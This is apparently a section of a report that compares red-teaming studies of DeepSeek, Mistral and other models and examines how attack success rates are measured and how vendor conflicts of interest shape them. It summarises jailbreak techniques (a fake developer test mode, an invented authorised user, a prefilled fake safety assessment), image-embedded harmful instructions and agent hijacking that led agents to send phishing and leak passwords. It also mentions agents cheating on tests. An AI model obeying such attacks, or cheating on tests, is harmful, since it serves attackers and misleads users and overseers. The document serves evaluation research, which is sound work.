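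They also tried about a dozen jailbreaks without any fine-tuning, this time on the full R1 as well. R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the others, especially on non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking, but the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks. This finding is much milder than Enkrypt AI's, though the study did not include o1. The study also gives a reason to distrust high success rates. One automated attack turned a question about lying to a doctor to get amphetamines into a vague question about a character in a story, and the judge still scored the answer as very harmful.

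*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reported the ratio closest to Enkrypt AI's. The researchers, from two Spanish universities, used a program to write 1,260 unsafe prompts, three for each combination of 14 topics, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. They gave the same prompts to the 70-billion-parameter R1 and to a test version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand all those it marked as unsafe or unclear. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%), a ratio of about 10 to 1.

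Much of this gap may be due to a filter. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe. They ran R1 on their own server, without such a filter. Of the 695 prompts that got through to o3-mini, 2.2% led to unsafe answers. The team had earlier given the same prompts to GPT-4o without this filter, and the judge had marked 79 answers as unsafe, about half the 161 it marked for R1 before the manual check. Arrieta and colleagues disclosed that they had access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme.

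In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

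CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI ran the models locally and did not use their makers' services. CAISI could have done this with the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, so filters may have helped some of the American models here too. The OpenAI models are also newer than R1-0528, which came out in May 2025.

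The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The mandate explains why CAISI chose these models, and the politics are a good reason to read the summary with care. But a difference of 86 percentage points is too large to attribute to framing, and the other tests found a difference in the same direction.

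The table compares the main results. Enkrypt AI's rates for o1 and GPT-4o are estimates based on its ratios. The GPT-4o comparison by Arrieta and colleagues uses the judge's count before the manual check.

| Test | DeepSeek model | Comparison model | DeepSeek | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | o1 | 45% | 4% | 11 |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | GPT-4o | 45% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Cisco | R1 | o1-preview | 100% | 26% | 3.8 |
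| Cisco | R1 | GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 1.2 |
| Arrieta and colleagues | R1 (70B) | o3-mini | 12% | 1.2% | 10 |
| Arrieta and colleagues | R1 (70B) | GPT-4o | 13% | 6% | 2 |
| CAISI | R1-0528 | US models | 94% | 8% | 12 |

The DeepSeek model did worse in every row, so Enkrypt AI was right about the direction of the difference. Its ratio of 11 is much less stable, because it depends on the comparison model and the strength of the attack. In all three tests that included GPT-4o, the gap between it and R1 was far smaller than the gap between R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models. Cisco's program broke o1-preview on 26% of requests, so even a model that failed every time could not have a ratio above 3.8. The ranking of models can also change, as Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems*, a test of closed models for Cisco, when they combined single-message attacks with attacks spread over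 a conversation.

### DeepSeek's own account

In September 2025, DeepSeek published its own safety tests in a *Nature* paper on R1. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which had been the main point of DeepSeek's critics.

*Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an online summary of the paper's safety section, gives R1 safety scores of more than 96% on three standard tests. On HarmBench, R1 scored 89.3% and GPT-4o 95.3%. DeepSeek attributed the difference mainly to requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which R1 often failed to refuse. Cisco drew its 50 requests from HarmBench too. R1 handled about nine in ten HarmBench requests safely in DeepSeek's test, but none in Cisco's, which used a program to search for jailbreaks. Together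 with FAR.AI's results before fine-tuning, this suggests that R1 had learned to refuse harmful requests, though jailbreaks could overcome its refusals. It contradicts BGR's claim that nobody needs a jailbreak and CSIS's remark that DeepSeek "has no safety guardrails".

DeepSeek also distinguished between the model alone and its hosted service, which adds what the company calls a risk control system. In DeepSeek's tests, this system made the service much safer, particularly against jailbreaks, but it is not part of the model that people download. Enkrypt AI's 45% figure could apply to R1 with or without such a filter.

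### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek's newer models have kept the same weakness. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field.

Someone had posted one of the jailbreaks on social media for an earlier model, V3.2. It pretended to switch on a developer test mode, took about 15 minutes of effort and worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Another invented a user with special authorisation. The third inserted a fake safety assessment at the start of the model's answer, so that the model appeared to have already approved the request. The jailbroken model remained nearly as good at biology, chemistry and programming as before, so its answers could be useful to an attacker.

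Struppek and colleagues carried out all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API. Either DeepSeek does not apply its risk control system there, or the system does not stop these attacks. Either way, developers who use the API cannot rely on the protection described in *Nature*.

The consequences grow as the models improve. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about eight months.

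Other developers' open-weight models have similar problems, to very different degrees. Cisco later tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1, with attacks spread over several messages. The attacks' success rates ranged from about 26% for a small Google model to about 93%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. In 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

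## The 2025 Mistral report and the debate over vendor assessments

In May 2025, three months after its report on DeepSeek R1, Enkrypt AI published a similar report on Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, two open-weight models from the French company Mistral. Both models accept images and text and answer in text. The *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers two dangers, child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) and CBRN weapons.

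### The tests on the Pixtral models

The testers wrote 500 prompts about CSEM and 200 about CBRN weapons, and turned each into an image-text pair. Enkrypt AI (2025) said in its May 8 press release that the harmful instructions were inside the images, where a filter that reads only text would miss them. Human reviewers helped judge the answers.

In Enkrypt AI's tests, an average of 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, and attacks seeking chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information succeeded 90% of the time. The company found the Pixtral models 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information.

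In the Mistral report, Enkrypt AI disclosed the number of prompts, the judge and how it accessed the models, all of which it had left out of its DeepSeek report. It reached Pixtral-Large through Amazon's Bedrock service and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's platform. It still did not state how many attempts it made per prompt, what settings it used or how often its reviewers agreed.

Some of the text seems to come from the January report on R1. One passage says the CBRN questions cover chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, as that report did, while another lists chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science. The summary names Claude 3 Sonnet as a comparison model, but the rest of the Mistral report names the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The advice is the same as for R1, and Enkrypt AI again did not test whether any of it would help.

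### What "60x" means on 500 prompts

There were 500 CSEM prompts, so if Pixtral-Large failed 60 times as often as each comparison model, each of those models failed at most about 8 (500 divided by 60), and fewer if Pixtral-Large refused some of the prompts. With 500 failures against 8, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 30 to about 125. The difference is far too large to be chance, but 60 is only a rough estimate of the ratio.

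The CBRN ratios are harder to interpret because the CBRN section gives 18 for Pixtral-Large, while the summary gives 40 for both Mistral models. If 180 of the 200 attacks on Pixtral-Large succeeded, a ratio of 18 implies 10 successes against each comparison model, and a ratio of 40 implies 4 or 5. The ratio of 40 may apply only to Pixtral-12B. Pixtral-12B would then have failed more than twice as often as Pixtral-Large, which is possible only if the 90% success rate is for Pixtral-12B and not the average of the two.

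Mistral did not dispute the figures when Euronews asked about them. According to Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, a spokesperson said the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. The spokesperson also called red teaming for such material essential and said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, told Euronews that it was in discussions with Mistral but was not currently working with it on any red teaming. Mistral had made a general commitment to child safety with Thorn the year before.

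### The October 2025 study of CBRN risks

Enkrypt AI's most substantial later study is *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on ten models, including Mistral Small and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers used 200 prompts of their own, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 180 from FORTRESS, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. They tested each prompt on each model in three ways, as a plain request, in disguised wording and inside a stronger jailbreak.

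For the company's own prompts, the median success rate across the ten models was 33.8% for plain requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did best, with rates between 2% and 28%, and Mistral Small did worst, at 89% to 96%. If both ranges describe the same tests, Mistral Small's rate was about 45 times Claude Opus 4's under one attack and only about 3 times under another.

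Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers to fewer plain requests than OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 (17% against 27%), but the jailbreak worked about equally well on both (86% and 84%). A tester could have presented the open model as safer than the closed one or as slightly less safe, depending on which test they reported.

The paper is far more open about its methods than the two earlier reports. Kumar and colleagues minimized the randomness in the models' answers, had two people rate every answer, and reported the raters' agreement (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They also shared their findings with the developers before publication. They kept their own prompts private to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check how dangerous the requests were.

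The company's marketing is less careful than the paper. The web page that offers the study to customers, *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, advertises "Shocking Discoveries" and gives different figures. It lists success rates of 81.7% for the strongest attacks and 38.2% for direct requests, with a range of 18.9% to 84.3% between models. The page may use averages where the paper uses medians, or it may use results from an earlier round of tests.

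### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial, which doctors use to judge how a treatment would work for patients in general. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that red teamers likewise want to know the probability that a given kind of attack would succeed. To define that probability, testers have to specify which answers count as harmful, which requests attackers would make, and what means attackers have, including how many tries they get.

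Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a program pick the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single answer. The number of tries can explain such a gap, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). In their own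 experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a high level of randomness, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without any jailbreak.

A test can be invalid because its requests are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another team had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. The other team had reported success rates above 80% in this category.

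The judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the first model looks safer. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking, as in one test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, where a rule-based judge found Claude 3.5 Sonnet easier to jailbreak than Claude Haiku (40% against 24%), while ChatGPT as the judge found it harder (36% against 64%).

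The DeepSeek report gives too little information to check either condition. Its harmful-content attack adapted to each model's answers, so if R1 got more tries than o1, the ratio of 11 is not a fair comparison. Enkrypt AI probably ran the same program on every model, but readers can't verify this. The company also printed mild answers as successful attacks, which is a reason to doubt the judge.

Judging errors can also work against the vendor by understating the ratio between two models' failure rates. If a judge caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, a model with a true rate of 1% would score about 4%, and one with a true rate of 48% would score about 45%. The measured ratio would be about 11, although the true ratio is 48. This happens because a few false alarms can make up most of the score of a model that almost never fails.

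The Mistral report is easier to defend on coherence, because Enkrypt AI used fixed sets of prompts, presumably the same for every model. Its validity is less certain. The CSEM reviewers looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language or a failure to disengage, so an attack could count as successful even if the answer gave an abuser no usable help. A strict standard makes sense for child safety, but some of the successful attacks may have produced answers that discuss abuse in order to prevent it. The printed CSEM answers from both models are framed as serving that purpose, and Enkrypt AI rightly blacked out most of the text, so readers can't judge how harmful the answers were.

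Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common that behaviour is. The Mistral report is stronger as an existence proof than as a measurement. It gave Mistral good reason to investigate, regardless of the true ratio.

The paper's six authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI models and so has an interest in how people read attack success rates. But Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, agrees with them. Its *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* lists nine questions to ask about any rate, including how many tries were made, how often the judge errs and what the success rate is without a jailbreak. If a paper does not answer them, Promptfoo advises treating its rate as "directional, not comparable". Both of Enkrypt AI's 2025 reports fall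 into that category, though the October study answers more of the questions, including the one about the success rate without a jailbreak.

### The conflict of interest

The first argument against vendor assessments is that vendors have a financial interest in the results. Enkrypt AI sells much of what its reports recommend, so alarm about a model is good for its sales.

The vendor also decides what to test and publish. According to the press release on the Mistral report, Enkrypt AI tested "several multimodal models" and such risks can occur in any of them, but the report focused on two from Mistral. The company also chooses the comparison models and the summary figures, and the summaries of both reports gave the largest usable ratios.

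Alarming findings bring vendors publicity as well as customers. Sahil Agarwal, the chief executive, called the Mistral findings "a wake-up call", and the "60 times" figure went into the Euronews headline. If vendors publish only their most alarming results, the public record will make models look worse than they are, even if every test is conducted honestly. This argument is a reason to discount the size of a vendor's figures, but it does not show that any particular figure is false. Enkrypt AI also publishes good ratings on its leaderboard, which counts against the strongest version of the argument.

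Evaluators without a product to sell can have the opposite bias. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing. He argues that shared funders and the movement of staff between organisations tie many of its members to the AI industry. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer, or who needs its permission for the next test, has a reason to be lenient. Enkrypt AI did not need permission to test open-weight models. However, it publishes nothing about its paid work for model developers without the client's consent.

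One argument for vendor assessments is their speed. Enkrypt AI tested R1 within days, while the US government's evaluation took eight months, and businesses were choosing models in the meantime. But the nonprofit FAR.AI was almost as fast and fully described its methods, so speed does not require a commercial motive or a report that lacks detail.

Another defence is that the developers' own tests are no more neutral. Concordia AI, which runs a risk-monitoring platform covering 15 developers, makes this point in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, saying that developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification. DeepSeek's favourable safety results for R1 are a good example. Vendors partly correct for the developers' bias by looking for failures that a developer would prefer not to advertise. This makes their tests useful, but it does not make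 their ratios more accurate.

The best defence of vendor assessments is that they can correctly identify which model is less safe even if they get the size of the gap wrong, as other groups' tests suggest for R1. The Mistral finding has weaker support. The October study ranked Mistral Small last of ten models, but Enkrypt also produced that study, and it tested a different model from the one in the Mistral report.

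### Public tests by other vendors

The AI security company Gray Swan (Kahn, 2026) launched a larger public record of model tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company says it tests each new release and publishes every result, which would prevent it from showing only the alarming ones. It has an independence policy, a way to report errors and a public list of changes.

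The tracker also defines each percentage. For chemical and biological weapons, it is the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and 2.9% on these tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. For cheating by agents, it is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

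A ratio between two models' attack success rates is much more useful to readers when the number of attempts is stated. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%, a ratio of 38 per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would break the first model 26% of the time and the second almost always, a ratio of about 4.

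Gray Swan still has a vendor's conflict of interest. It writes and grades the tests. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are harmful. One entry in the change list, for a version of the Nemotron model, is labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company seems to be grading something of its own. Press coverage largely ignored this. Whitehead (2026) called the tracker independent in the headline, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and reported that open models did worst.

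Scale AI, which also sells red teaming, reached a similar conclusion about open models in November 2026. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, reported that the leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best under 1%. The open model was therefore more than 44 times as likely to break the rules as the two best closed models, but perhaps only about 3 times as likely as the worst. Scale AI did not state these ratios. Oathout and colleagues also advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

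### Proposals for independent assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies, finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. It also finds that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators with this kind of access can answer questions that no outside jailbreak test can, but the developer grants the access and can presumably withdraw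 it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, shows what such a policy can contain. Transluce disclosed that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue and donations from OpenAI employees 6%. It also promises to state whether a developer paid for an evaluation, and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

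Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers the standard too weak. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one, and that it can't stop developers from using future access to influence an evaluation.

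Anthropic's rule on equity and Transluce's disclosures deal with money from the developers under test. Enkrypt AI's interest in its DeepSeek and Mistral reports was different, because it sold safeguards to the people who use those models. To address that interest, a vendor would have to disclose which of its products address the weaknesses it reports and list every model it tested, including those that did well. It could also name its comparison models before running the tests, so that nobody could pick them afterward to get a larger ratio.

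Disclosure would not make different testers' results comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, partly attributes this problem to a lack of technical standards, which leaves each assessor to design and analyse tests in its own way.
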